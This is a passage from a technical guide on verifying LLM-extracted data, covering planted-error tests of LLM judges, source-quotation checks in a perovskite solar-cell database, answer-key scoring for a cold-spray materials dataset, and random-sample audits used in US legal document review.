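| Judge | Caught from the texts alone (of 24) | With the incomplete register | With a warning that the register was incomplete |
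|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

All four judges caught fewer errors with the register than without it, and they usually approved the wrong answer without comment. The results were similar when Shah and colleagues removed a different, partly overlapping set of 24. When they changed "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, the judges caught few of the errors that the register had made them miss.

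The warning helped three of the judges, but it also led to objections to correct answers. The test included 48 correct answers that cited a standard which a newer one had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to none of these when it had the incomplete register, and to eight when it also had the warning. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the register to relying on the texts, without weighing one against the other.

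Registers of contracts and publications also have gaps. It is safer to run the lookup as a program, have the judge read the documents without seeing the lookup's result, and send any disagreement to a person.

### A spreadsheet with swapped rows

In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check details that one of them had extracted by hand into a spreadsheet for a review of research on health and town planning. They gave Claude the rows for ten documents, along with the documents themselves. Claude described the extraction as accurate and suggested small improvements, which was reasonable, since a second person had found no significant errors.

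The researchers then planted 39 errors and asked again. Claude found two.

| Planted error | Found |
|---|---|
| Wrong publication year | 1 of 10 |
| Wrong type of policy objective | 0 of 7 |
| Contents of two columns swapped | 0 of 8 |
| Contents of rows swapped, so text belonged to another document | 0 of 10 |
| Random sentence inserted | 1 of 4 |

Claude approved the swapped cells and cited pages that supposedly contained the text, so a page reference is not evidence until someone checks that the text is on that page.

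This test used one model from 2024, which checked five long documents at a time, and current models would probably do better. They would still need to be tested on data with known errors. Claude happened to be right when it approved the original spreadsheet, but it also approved the damaged one, so its approval was almost no evidence that a spreadsheet was accurate. Stewart-Evans and colleagues could discover this only because they knew where the errors were.

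### Testing a checker with planted errors

A few planted errors are enough to test a program that compares files. Testing an LLM judge or a human reviewer takes more care:

1. Choose some records and check them against the source by hand.
2. Make copies with one error each. Include dropped records, invented records, altered values, values swapped between rows and false merges.
3. Mix in untouched records, including some that look suspicious but are correct.
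4. Run the checker with the prompt, model and settings that it will have in real use, and don't reveal that the errors are planted.
5. Count an error as caught only if the checker identifies it, and calculate a separate detection rate for each kind.
6. Count false alarms on the untouched records.

The suspicious but correct records help detect a checker that rejects everything of a certain type. In a trial run, Shah and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 outdated citations, but it also rejected 43 of 48 answers that cited the same documents at a date when they were still current.

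Requiring judges to object for the right reason matters because a test that counted any objection as a catch would reward a judge for objecting often. In the main experiment, three of the four judges objected to about two in five correct answers that cited the newer standard, and none of those objections was about the standard being out of date.

Before planting an omission, the user should search the whole record for other mentions of the same fact, because Fox and colleagues' deletions often left one behind. The number of planted errors also affects how precisely the test measures a judge's detection rate. If a judge catches 15 of 30 planted omissions, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

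Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones, and clean test records can make false alarms look rarer than they will be in practice. After the test, the user should therefore run the checker on a batch of real output and have a person examine some of the records it flagged and some it passed.

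## A solar-cell database: tracing each value to its source

Checking a value takes much less time when the record shows where in the source it came from. A link to a single sentence saves more time than a link to a whole document.

Perovskites are crystalline materials used in a fast-improving type of solar cell. Researchers built a database of 42,400 perovskite devices by hand from about 15,000 papers, but it stops at 2021. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (Shabih, Näsström and colleagues, 2026) describes PERLA, a system that continues the work with a language model and no human curators. PERLA has added 7,816 devices from 2,582 papers.

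### From paper to database entry

PERLA processes a paper in six steps:

1. A program watches journals' feeds for experimental papers on perovskite cells and downloads those that are free to read.
2. Software extracts the text from the PDF. It does not extract data from figures or supplementary files.
3. Claude Sonnet 4 fills in a *schema*, a fixed set of fields such as efficiency, voltage, layers and processing steps, for each device in the paper. The software prevents the model from adding fields of its own.
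4. If the output does not fit the schema, the program sends it back with the error message, up to three times.
5. Other programs convert the units and remove values that fail automated checks.
6. The program uploads each device as a separate entry to NOMAD, a public repository for materials data, with a link to the paper's DOI.

The retries only fix the format. An efficiency of 31.2% fits the schema as well as the correct 21.3%, so the automated checks have to catch the error.

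### Searching for the number, then testing the physics

As one check for invented numbers, a program searches the paper for each value the model extracts and deletes any it can't find. Authors write the same number in different ways, so a search for an efficiency of 21.3% also accepts "21.30", "0.213" and the rounded "21%". A search for a voltage of 0.548 volts also accepts "548", the value in millivolts.

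This flexibility avoids deleting correct values, but it lets some invented ones through. If a paper mentions a humidity of 21%, an invented efficiency of 21.3% could pass. The search also covers the whole paper, so a value could pass because its number appears there for a different device.

The other check uses a physical relation between four of the extracted values:

efficiency (%) = current density × voltage × fill factor ÷ 100

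(Current density is in milliamps per square centimetre, voltage is in volts, and fill factor, a measure of how close the cell comes to its ideal output, is in percent. The formula assumes standard sunlight.)

The program discards a device if the calculated efficiency differs from the reported one by more than 0.2 percentage points. This check doesn't require a separate set of correct values. Suppose a paper reports a device with a current density of 24.0, a voltage of 1.12, a fill factor of 79.2 and an efficiency of 21.3%. The formula also gives 21.3%. If the model took a voltage of 1.08 from the next row of the table, the formula would give 20.5%, and the program would discard the device.

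This check has similar blind spots. If the model copies all four values from the wrong row, they still agree with each other. If one of the four is missing, the program can't run the check.

In the published comparison, 99.6% of PERLA's devices and 82.2% of those in the older, hand-built database satisfied the formula. PERLA had already removed the devices that failed, so the comparison doesn't show that the model was more accurate than people. Some of the older entries are also averages over several cells, and averages need not satisfy the formula exactly.

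### Precise values, many of them missing

Shabih and colleagues tested the extraction on 20 papers describing 101 devices and scored it against an answer key made by people. The table shows some of the results for Claude Sonnet 4.

| Field | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 95.0% | 88.5% |
| Fill factor | 93.0% | 77.6% |
| Current density | 95.8% | 51.1% |
| Voltage | 94.4% | 50.8% |
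| Band gap (a property of the light-absorbing material) | 77.3% | 48.7% |
| Temperature of a processing step | 82.8% | 24.2% |
| Layer thickness | 90.3% | 13.2% |

The paper's headline precision of above 90% holds for the main performance values but not for every field. The researchers chose to favour precision over recall, so the model missed about half of the voltages and most of the layer thicknesses. Without those voltages, the physics check can't run on many devices.

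These scores are for the model's output before the automated checks. Shabih and colleagues expect the full pipeline to do better, which is reasonable for precision. But the checks can lower recall, not raise it, because they only remove values.

### How exact a link can be

A link to the source can be more or less specific:

| Level | Example | What a checker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Document | The paper's DOI | Search the whole paper for the value |
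| Page | Page 6 | Search one page |
| Passage | A quoted sentence or table row | Find the quote and read around it |
| Character position | Characters 18,204 to 18,251 | Open the paper at the highlighted words |

PERLA's entries link to a document, but the simplified schema that Shabih and colleagues print has no field for a page or a quotation. Anyone who doubts an efficiency has to find it in the paper themselves. Three computer scientists drew this distinction in a set of slides, *Data Provenance* (2001), where they wrote "Data provenance ≠ document provenance".

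Models miscount character positions, so asking for them is a mistake. *Attributable by Construction* (2026), which deals with summaries of several documents, instead has the model copy out a quotation, which a program then finds in the document to record its position. The quotation should be long enough to occur only once, since "21.3%" alone may appear in the abstract, a table and the conclusion.

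### Where a value came from and why it is there

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) gave database researchers their basic vocabulary for provenance. It distinguishes *where-provenance*, the location from which a piece of data was copied, from *why-provenance*, the source data that influenced whether the result exists.

*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) illustrates the difference with a travel website. One table lists agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists their tours. A user asks for the phone number of every agency that offers boat tours, and the answer includes HarborCruz, 831-3000. The number's where-provenance is the phone column of HarborCruz's row in the agency table. The why-provenance is that row and a row in the tour table listing a HarborCruz boat trip to Monterey. If someone deleted the boat trip, HarborCruz would drop out of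 the answer, although its phone number would still be in the agency table.

For an efficiency of 21.3%, the where-provenance may be one table cell. The why-provenance also includes the row label that names the device, the paragraph on how that device was made, and perhaps a caption that identifies the value as an average or the best result. A quotation usually includes only the where-provenance, but a checker needs the rest to decide whether the value belongs in the record.

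Database software can work out both kinds because it can track exactly what the user's query did. With a language model, there is no such query to trace. Any quotation it supplies is also generated text and can be wrong in the same way as the value.

The World Wide Web Consortium's *PROV-DM* (2013) is a standard format for recording provenance. It describes *entities*, such as a paper or a database entry, *activities*, such as an extraction run, and *agents*, the people or software responsible. It can also record that one entity was derived from another. If a model version turns out to be faulty, the user can use this information to find every record it produced. But the consortium deliberately left open how to establish a derivation, so a correctly formatted provenance file can still link a record to the wrong paper.

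### Testing one efficiency value

Suppose each record came with a quotation. A checker could then put three questions to an extracted efficiency:

- Does the quotation appear in the paper word for word?
- Does it contain the extracted value?
- Does it support that value for this device, and not another?

A hypothetical paper contains the sentence "Treated cells reached an efficiency of 21.3%, while untreated cells reached 19.8%." The table below shows four possible records.

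| Device | Value | Quotation | In the paper? | Contains the value? | Supports it for this device? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 21.3% | The full sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Treated | 23.1% | The full sentence | Yes | No | No |
| Untreated | 21.3% | The full sentence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Treated | 21.3% | "Treated devices achieved 21.3%" | No | Yes | Yes |

A program can easily answer the first two questions for every record, but the third needs judgement. In the untreated record, the quotation is genuine and contains the number, but the number belongs to the other group of cells. A value could also be another laboratory's result that the paper cites for comparison.

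This judgement is hard even for specialists. Thirteen perovskite researchers extracted data by hand for Shabih and colleagues, and all of them agreed in only 13% of cases. A common problem was paragraphs that gave results for several devices without making clear which result belonged to which device.

Keyword rules can automate part of the judgement. In *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), two models extracted 76 fields from test records, with a quotation for each value. One model, Qwen-plus, gave 65 g (65 times the acceleration of gravity) as the level at which a test should be aborted, but the quoted sentence gave 65 g as a limit on how strongly the satellite part could respond. The value passed a check for the quotation and the number. A further rule then removed it because the quotation did not mention aborting.

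For solar cells, a similar rule could require the quotation to include the device's name. This rule would still accept the untreated record above, because the sentence names both groups. Wu and colleagues wrote their rules after seeing the models' errors, so the rules would probably catch fewer errors on new documents.

A person or an LLM judge has to check the remaining cases, and should see the table headings and neighbouring sentences as well as the quotation. Judges are better suited to this task than to checking whether anything is missing, since the judges of clinical notes were much better at spotting unsupported content than omissions.

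### Quotations that don't match

Models often reword passages they present as quotations. *EVis+* (2026), a system for exploring geoscience data, produced 1,338 quoted passages from research papers. A program found only 24.1% of them word for word in the papers. Another 41.9% were at least 90% similar to a passage in the papers, and 26.8% were looser paraphrases. The system also credited 57 passages to the wrong publication.

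Other models copy more accurately, especially from short texts. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (Wang, 2026) used a model to extract traits such as light tolerance from short descriptions of about 410,000 plants and animals. A program rejected about 15% of the model's proposed values because the quotations given to support them were not in the description.

A correct value can fail the match. Wu and colleagues' checks deleted 61 fields, 53 of which were correct. Many of the quotations were abbreviated or incomplete. It is therefore better to send a failed match back to the model, or to a person, than to delete the value immediately. Wu and colleagues later asked the model once more for the important fields that had failed. They also accepted a quotation with an ellipsis if every fragment appeared in the source in the right order.

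Ignoring trivial differences also helps. Rogic, Mancarci and colleagues (2026), in *Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines*, compared a strict match, which ignored only capital letters and spacing, with one that also removed all punctuation. Removing punctuation stops a changed hyphen from counting as a failure, but it can hide a wrong number, because "21.3" and "2.13" both become "213". A program can use the looser match to find the passage and then compare the numbers exactly.

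Numbers seem easier to trace than prose. In *VERDICT* (2026), which extracted data from chemistry articles, 98.3% of 235 numeric values could be found in their source articles, while only half of 653 supporting snippets closely matched the wording there. But 15 of those numbers were in the wrong field. A search for the number alone, like PERLA's, would have missed all 15 errors.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

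The largest failures come when a model cites web pages in a research report. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to research questions online and write reports with links. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific claim in only 39 to 77% of cases. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, but only 47.7% supported the claim.

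Letting the models search more lowered the share of their claims that were supported. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, that share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

These figures may understate how accurate the citations are. Another language model judged the claims and counted uncertain cases as failures. The software also applied each link to all the unlinked sentences before it in the same passage, including some that the link may not have been meant to support. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 78% to 94% of citations were accurate on a different benchmark. The rate depends on the system and how strict the scoring is, but even 94% would leave 600 unsupported values in a table of 10,000.

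Filling in fixed fields from one document should be easier than writing a report from many. Wang read 100 of the plant and animal records and judged that the quotation supported the value in every one. However, Wang had built the database and was the only judge. Each description also covered a single species, so the model had little chance of quoting a fact about the wrong one. That mistake is easier to make with a solar-cell paper that describes a dozen similar devices.

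A supporting quotation shows only that the record matches its source. A language model wrote Wang's species descriptions, so an exact quotation saying that a plant is harmless to pets doesn't show that it is.

A stricter rule can at least keep unsupported values out of the table. *BatteryLake* (2026), a system for curating battery data, requires every value to have a quotation that appears in the named source and supports the value. Otherwise, the field must record that the value is not stated in the source. Software can check that the quotation appears in the source, but deciding whether it supports the value still requires judgement.

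### Listing the passages that no record uses

All of these tests start from a record, so they can't find a device that has no record. They can also miss gaps within a record. Wu and colleagues deliberately removed one of three vibration axes from a list, and the quotation check passed the shortened list because both remaining axes were in the source. Only a comparison with the second model's extraction revealed the gap.

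Links can help find omissions if the user follows them in the other direction. Cheney and colleagues describe provenance as putting a distinct tag on every part of the input and seeing which tags reach the output. The tags that never arrive mark the places to look for dropped records:

1. Divide the source into sentences and table rows, and number them.
2. Find each record's quotation in the source, and tick off the passages it covers.
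3. List the passages without a tick.
4. Keep those that look as if they describe a source item, such as sentences with a percentage and the word "efficiency".
5. Have a person or a model read what is left.

Here is how this might look for part of an imaginary paper:

| Passage | Record that quotes it |
|---|---|
| Treated cells reached an efficiency of 21.3%. | Device 1 |
| Untreated cells reached an efficiency of 19.8%. | Device 2 |
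| Cells on plastic film reached an efficiency of 17.6%. | None |
| Kim's group reported an efficiency of 20.1% for a similar design. | None |
| Treatment therefore raised the efficiency to 21.3%. | None |
| We stored all cells at 21% humidity. | None |

The keyword filter removes the sentence about humidity and leaves three passages. One describes a dropped record, one gives another group's result, and one repeats a value that the table already has. A program could also hide passages whose number is already in a record, but it would also hide a passage about a missing device with the same efficiency.

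This list shows which of the passages that reached the model, as recorded in a coverage log, contributed nothing to the output. The list also includes devices that the model extracted correctly but an automated check then discarded.

Ticking off whole sentences can hide missing values. If a sentence gives an efficiency and a voltage, quoting it for the efficiency ticks it off even when the voltage field is empty. Since Claude Sonnet 4 missed about half of the voltages, a user of PERLA would do better to tick off individual numbers. A program can list every number followed by a unit from the schema, such as V or mA/cm², and show which ones are not in any field. Long quotations cause a similar problem, because quoting an entire table ticks off every row. The model should quote one row for each device.

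The user can test this list too by deleting a few correct records from a copy of the table and checking that their passages appear on it.

Document links are enough to find papers that produced no records, through a set difference on DOIs. Some of these papers will have no suitable devices, but extraction may have failed for others.

Neither list can include a paper that never entered the pipeline. PERLA's filter rejects any paper whose title or abstract mentions certain computational methods, even if the researchers also built and measured real cells. Over 106 days, the system identified 311 relevant papers but could download only 75, because the other 236 were not free to read.

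## A materials dataset: scoring extracted records against a hand-made answer key

Scoring extracted records against an answer key, as Shabih and colleagues did for PERLA, can reveal both extra and missing records. Making a key takes a lot of work, and the scores depend on how the user matches the extracted records to those in the key and on what counts as correct.

Cold spraying builds up a metal coating by firing powder at a surface faster than sound. *HUGO-CS* (Price, Miller and colleagues, 2026) presents a table of 4,383 cold-spray experiments from 1,124 publications, with 144 fields for details such as the powder, the gas and the strength of the finished metal. OpenAI's o4-mini first extracted the records. Software then flagged articles where the output looked wrong or incomplete, and people relabeled most of those by hand.

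Labeling an article took a person 91 minutes on average, so labeling all 1,124 would have taken about 1,700 hours. To test the records that nobody had relabeled, the researchers labeled 20 randomly chosen unflagged articles, about 30 hours' work. One article had no eligible results, and the other 19 contained 80 experiments. The model had extracted 77 records, 69 of which matched a true experiment.

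precision = 69 ÷ 77 = 89.6%

recall = 69 ÷ 80 = 86.3%

The totals of 77 and 80 differ by only three, but the model missed 11 experiments and returned eight surplus records.

### Surplus records without invented values

Price and colleagues counted an experiment only if it involved cold-sprayed metal, had its own set of processing and testing conditions, had at least one reported property from a list, and was new to the article describing it.

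One article tested six samples for both tensile properties and hardness. The model reported twelve experiments, six with tensile results and six with hardness results. From another article, it extracted two strength values that summarized an earlier paper's experiments. The six extra records from the first article and the two from the second would account for all eight surplus records, and all of these values were real measurements.

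A single article can therefore change the score a lot. Without the article that the model split, precision would be 63 out of 65, or 97%, so an answer key of 20 articles gives only a rough estimate.

Many of the missed experiments had results that appeared only in figures, and the model received only text, so a better prompt would not have recovered them. One article, for example, plotted the hardness of its four samples but never printed the numbers.

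### Pairing output records with true ones

Scoring has three steps:

1. Pair each output record with at most one true record.
2. Count the records left over on each side. Those in the output lower precision, and those in the key lower recall.
3. Compare the fields within each pair.

The simplest way to pair records is to match them on a key field or a combination of fields. *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (2026) uses a combination that includes the type of test and the cell line. Matching this way fails when several records share the same combination. *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (2026) notes that a single paper on breaking down PET plastic often reports several runs with the same catalyst and solvent.

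The alternative is to calculate how similar every output record is to every true record from the same article, then choose the pairs. Price and colleagues averaged the similarity over all fields, using relative error for numbers and spelling similarity for text. Here is a made-up example with two records on each side:

| | True record A | True record B |
|---|---|---|
| Output record X | 0.9 | 0.8 |
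| Output record Y | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A *greedy* method takes the most similar pair first. Here it matches X with A, which leaves Y with B, for a total similarity of 1.0. Matching X with B and Y with A gives 1.6. The *Hungarian algorithm* finds the pairing with the highest total, and a spreadsheet user can ask a model to write a script that runs it. Price and colleagues used this algorithm, while *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) used the greedy method on crop research.

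The crop study also set no minimum similarity for a match. Without one, an invented record can pair with a true record that the model missed, and the two errors look like one record with many wrong values. *Chronos* (2026), a system for historical sources, rejects any pair whose texts are less than 80% similar, so both records count as unmatched. Price and colleagues describe no minimum, so some of their 69 matches may be poor.

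### How one split record changes the score

Suppose an article reports three experiments at different gas temperatures, and the model splits the second one.

| | Temperature | Strength | Hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
| True record 1 | 400 °C | 210 MPa | 95 HV |
| True record 2 | 500 °C | 240 MPa | 102 HV |
| True record 3 | 600 °C | 265 MPa | 110 HV |
| Output record 1 | 400 °C | 210 MPa | 95 HV |
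| Output record 2 | 500 °C | 240 MPa | – |
| Output record 3 | 500 °C | – | 102 HV |
| Output record 4 | 600 °C | 265 MPa | 110 HV |

Every value in the output is right, and no value is missing from it. But true record 2 can pair with only one of the two halves, so the other half is surplus. Three common scoring rules give three different results:

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Each matched pair counts in full | 3 ÷ 4 = 75% | 3 ÷ 3 = 100% |
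| Each pair counts by its share of matching fields | 2.67 ÷ 4 = 67% | 2.67 ÷ 3 = 89% |
| A pair counts only if every field is right | 2 ÷ 4 = 50% | 2 ÷ 3 = 67% |

The HUGO-CS figures use the first rule, so 89.6% is the share of records that had a counterpart, not the share that were correct in every field. With 144 fields, far fewer records would pass the third rule.

If the model had kept record 2 whole and invented a fourth experiment, precision under the first rule would also be 75%. Because a split and an invention can produce the same score, a person should read the unmatched records and sort them by cause. For HUGO-CS, that meant reading eight records. A false merge lowers recall instead of precision.

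### Format, fields, values and support

*Benchmarks*, standard tests for comparing models, often measure several properties of the same output. A file in a valid format can still lack fields, or have every field but contain wrong values.

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, gave 21 models a text, a question and a set of fields to fill in. The answers had to be in JSON, a text format that software can read. These are the results for GPT-5.4 on 5,000 questions about Wikipedia passages:

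| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| JSON Pass Rate | Answers in the required format | 99.9% |
| Path Recall | Expected fields that are present | 99.6% |
| Value Accuracy | Fields whose value exactly matches the key | 82.5% |
| Perfect Response | Answers with no differences from the key | 48.6% |

A user who tested only the format would have found almost no errors. GLM-4.7, the best model on this material, reached a Value Accuracy of 83.0%.

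Some of the "wrong" values are harmless. The benchmark gives no credit for "First of December" if the key has "December 1st". It also compares lists by position. If a model drops the first of ten different entries and copies the other nine perfectly, each of the nine moves up one place and counts as wrong. Comparing by position makes sense for a meeting's speaking turns, but for a table of contracts it would turn one omission into ten errors.

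A model can also score well on individual fields and still make errors in many records. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested models on 995 short messages, such as requests to take sick leave or borrow equipment. GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.96 on individual fields, but 473 of its 995 records contained at least one error.

Tenckhoff and colleagues count missing fields, blank fields and wrong values separately, so their results show how errors change when software forces the output into the required format. Forcing the format nearly eliminated blank values for DeepSeek-R1 14B, but the number of perfect records fell from 433 to 364 because more values were wrong. Wrong values are harder to find than blanks, so this makes the table harder to check.

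None of these scores shows whether the source supports a value. The measure that Singh and colleagues call "Faithfulness" counts the words an answer shares with the key, not with the source.

Kim, Kim and Jeong (2025), in *NEXT-EVAL*, dealt with support by having models return positions on a web page instead of text. The test used 164 pages with 12,278 records, such as product listings. A program can look up the text at each position, so the model can't make up a price, though it can give a position that doesn't exist or combine positions from two products. For each pair of records, the researchers calculated:

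overlap = positions in both records ÷ positions in either record

They chose the pairing with the highest total overlap, then divided that total by the number of output records for precision and by the number of true records for recall. This is the partial-credit rule from the split-record example.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored an F1 of 0.10 when it received each page as simplified web code, and on 91% of the pages at least one of its records pointed to nothing. When it instead received a plain list of positions with their text, its F1 rose to 0.96 and the share of pages with such a record fell to 3%. The pages and the model were the same, so a low score may reflect how the user supplied the source.

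A second benchmark called *ExtractBench*, not the one with the long citation lists, scores values and support separately. It counts a value as supported only if the value is correct and the model also marks the right place on the page. (The company behind the benchmark sells an extraction product, which ranks first on it.)

### Averages that hide missing records

Field accuracy for HUGO-CS was 94.55%, which sounds better than the record scores, partly because most experiments leave many of the 144 fields blank and a blank that matches a blank counts as correct. If an experiment fills 30 fields and the model finds 24 of them, the model's accuracy is 138 ÷ 144, or 96%, although it missed a fifth of the values. When Price and colleagues counted only non-blank fields, precision was 84.95% and recall was 79.07%.

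Some of those errors also came from figures. Articles often give a test specimen's dimensions only in a drawing, and accuracy for specimen width was 60.87%. Other errors are debatable, because the model filled free-text fields with details it had already recorded elsewhere, while people left those fields blank.

Field scores usually leave out missed experiments, since there is no pair to compare. Suppose an article has ten experiments with eight values each, and the model drops one and copies the rest perfectly. All 72 values in the nine pairs are right, so the score is 100%. Counting the dropped experiment's values as omissions, as the crop study does, gives 72 ÷ 80, or 90%.

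Multiplying the two recall figures for HUGO-CS gives a rough idea of the combined effect:

0.8625 × 0.7907 ≈ 68%

So if the missed experiments had as many values as the others, the model captured about two thirds of the values reported in these articles. A user who saw only the 94.55% would not know this.

Weighting can also hide omissions. *LitXBench* (2026), a test of extracting materials experiments, combines four F1 scores into one and gives measured values half the weight. That may suit its purpose, but someone looking for missing processing conditions would need the separate scores.

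In the second *ExtractBench*, only repeated records, such as the rows of a list, can make precision and recall differ. A large gap between the two therefore points to dropped or surplus records, not wrong values. Equal precision and recall don't rule out either error, as the 10,000-row example showed. An overall average can also hide poor results on long documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages but 27.9% on those of more than 50, where models often stopped before the end of a list.

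### A stricter definition of a valid record

The score also depends on who decides whether a record is valid and what rule they use. *From Prompt to Variable* (Gun, 2026) used four models to search 15,600 annual reports of US companies for economic shocks. The prompt defined a current or past shock as an economy-wide or sector-wide event that, according to the report, was affecting or had affected the company. Each record needed a quotation and a label, which was either "other" or one of 42 named events, such as Brexit.

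Gun had no answer key for these records, so two LLM judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, compared samples of them with the reports. There were two audits:

- The first compared 150 records that the original software had discarded with 150 that it had kept. The software rejected a model's whole response if any part failed a check. For one company, four faulty quotations about business risks were enough to discard a shock record that had passed its own checks.
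- The second compared 200 records that came from reading two more sections of the reports with 200 from the section on risks.

The audits were *blind*, meaning Gun did not tell the judges which group a record came from. Opus read each record twice, and a third reading settled disagreements. A record was strictly valid if its quotation supported the event, the event affected the whole economy or a sector, the label was right, and the event had actually affected the company. A lenient version dropped the last condition.

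| Records | Strict, Opus 5.5 | Strict, GPT-6.2 Sol | Lenient, Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded by the software | 28.2% | 25.3% | 61.2% |
| Kept by the software | 31.9% | 30.8% | 60.8% |
| From the additional sections | 44.3% | 37.6% | 62.2% |
| From the risk section | 33.3% | 31.0% | 64.6% |

Dropping one condition raised the share of valid records by 18 to 33 points, with no change to the records themselves.

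The strict rules were also tougher than the extraction prompt in several places. For instance, they excluded any effect that the report described only as possible, with words like "could" or "may". To find out how much this mattered, Gun had Opus reread the 448 records it had rejected, using only the extraction prompt as the standard. Opus still rejected 381, so the strict rules had excluded 67 records that the prompt allowed. Gun estimates that 45% of the records were correct under the prompt, compared with 36% under the strict rules. Most of the rejected records were wrong by either standard, so the strict rules are not the main reason for the low scores.

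Comparisons between groups depended less on the scoring rules. Opus rated the discarded records 3.8 points lower than the kept ones under the strict rules and 0.4 points higher under the lenient ones. Neither difference was statistically detectable, but the sample was too small to rule out the discarded records being 16 points worse under the strict rules. Anyone comparing two models or two prompts should score both outputs with the same rubric.

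The judges are a weak point of the audits. Both rejected all 90 records in which Gun had planted a defect, but those were clear-cut errors. They gave the same strict verdict on 86% of the audited records. When they reread 60 records that Opus had already accepted twice, Opus accepted 57 and GPT-6.2 Sol only 42. No person checked the verdicts, so the audits don't show which judge was right when they disagreed.

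These audits started from existing records and could not reveal missing ones, so Gun checked for omissions separately. Opus read 40 risk sections in which none of the four models had found a current or past shock, and it found none either. GPT-6.2 Sol read 22 of the same sections and flagged six, all under "other". An empty result was therefore stronger evidence that a section contained no named events than that it contained nothing in the vaguer "other" category.

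### Finding and avoiding errors in the key

Answer keys can be wrong too, as many labels in Zhang and colleagues' document collections apparently were. *amc* (2025), which describes a system that sorts astronomy papers by the telescope they used, warns that users often wrongly assume human labels are perfect. It recommends having several reviewers agree on the labels for a small set of about 100 examples. Comparing one person's labels with that set shows how often people make mistakes, which gives a realistic target for the model.

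The usual way to look for errors in an answer key is to review the records where the model disagrees with it. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) did this for two models that labeled arguments. The human label was wrong in 10 of the 35 cases where o3-mini disagreed with it (28.6%) and in 13 of the 31 cases where GPT-4o did (41.9%).

Correcting only those labels and recalculating the score would be a mistake. Each correction turns an apparent error into a correct answer, so the score can only rise. When the person and the model make the same mistake, their answers agree, so nobody checks them. A fairer review would include a random sample of the agreements.

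An answer key made with the help of models can repeat their errors. For its real documents, the second *ExtractBench* accepts a value when several extraction systems agree on it, and a reviewer settles the rest. It uses systems from different developers because related models share mistakes. If all the systems misread a value in the same way, the mistake still goes into the key, and a model that reads the page correctly loses a point.

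For very long lists, the same benchmark generates the records first and then a document that contains them, so the answer key is exact however long the list is. This is an easy way to test whether a model stops before the end of the list, but it doesn't test how the model handles a paper that prints its results only in a figure.

People have to make answer keys for real documents by hand. The first *ExtractBench* took 67.9 hours of human work for 35 documents, including about eight hours for each company report. People who make a key should write down the counting rule before they start and label the documents without seeing the model's output. If they see the output, they may overlook the same records the model did.

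## Legal document review: auditing a random sample

Price and colleagues chose their 20 articles at random, so the scores also apply approximately to the unflagged articles that nobody relabeled. The precision of that estimate depends mostly on the sample size. Lawyers in the United States have argued about such samples for more than a decade, and some court orders in their cases give detailed instructions for auditing one.

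Each side in an American civil lawsuit must give the other the relevant documents it asks for, a process called *discovery*. Lawyers call a document that fits a request *responsive*. A large company may have millions of files to sort. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues) cites a 2012 survey that attributed about 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents to reviewing them.

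Courts have accepted *technology-assisted review* (TAR) since 2012. In its most common form, people mark documents as responsive or not, and a program learns from their decisions to pick the remaining documents most likely to be responsive for them to review next. When few responsive documents are turning up, the lawyers stop and leave the rest unread. The other side can't search the unread documents, so it wants evidence that they contain little of value.

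### The Broiler Chicken protocol

Chicken buyers in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* accused producers of fixing prices. In January 2018, the magistrate judge ordered every party to test its document review with the same protocol (Gilbert, 2018). The protocol divides a party's documents into groups and takes a random sample from each, which statisticians call *stratified sampling*.

| Group | Documents sampled |
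|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 500 |
| Read by a person and marked not responsive | 500 |
| Excluded by the software and never read | 2,000 |

If people read everything, the third group doesn't exist, and the sample from the second group grows to 2,500.

The party then mixes the 3,000 documents together and removes every sign of which group each came from. A lawyer who knows the case decides again whether each one is responsive. That lawyer may have worked on the original review but can't see the earlier decisions, so the audit is blind. The other side then receives a list of all 3,000 documents, showing each one's group and new decision. It also gets a copy of each responsive document that the review had missed, unless the document is legally privileged.

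For each group, the protocol scales the sample up to the whole:

estimated responsive documents = size of group × responsive documents in sample ÷ size of sample

recall = found ÷ (found + wrongly marked by people + never read)

A made-up example in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* uses these sample sizes on five million documents. (ACEDS is an association of specialists in electronic discovery. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the piece, advises plaintiffs, who usually want stricter tests.)

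| | Marked responsive | Marked not responsive | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sampled | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Responsive in sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated responsive | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

Recall is 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%. The third group gets the largest sample because it is so big that each responsive document found there stands for 2,000 others.

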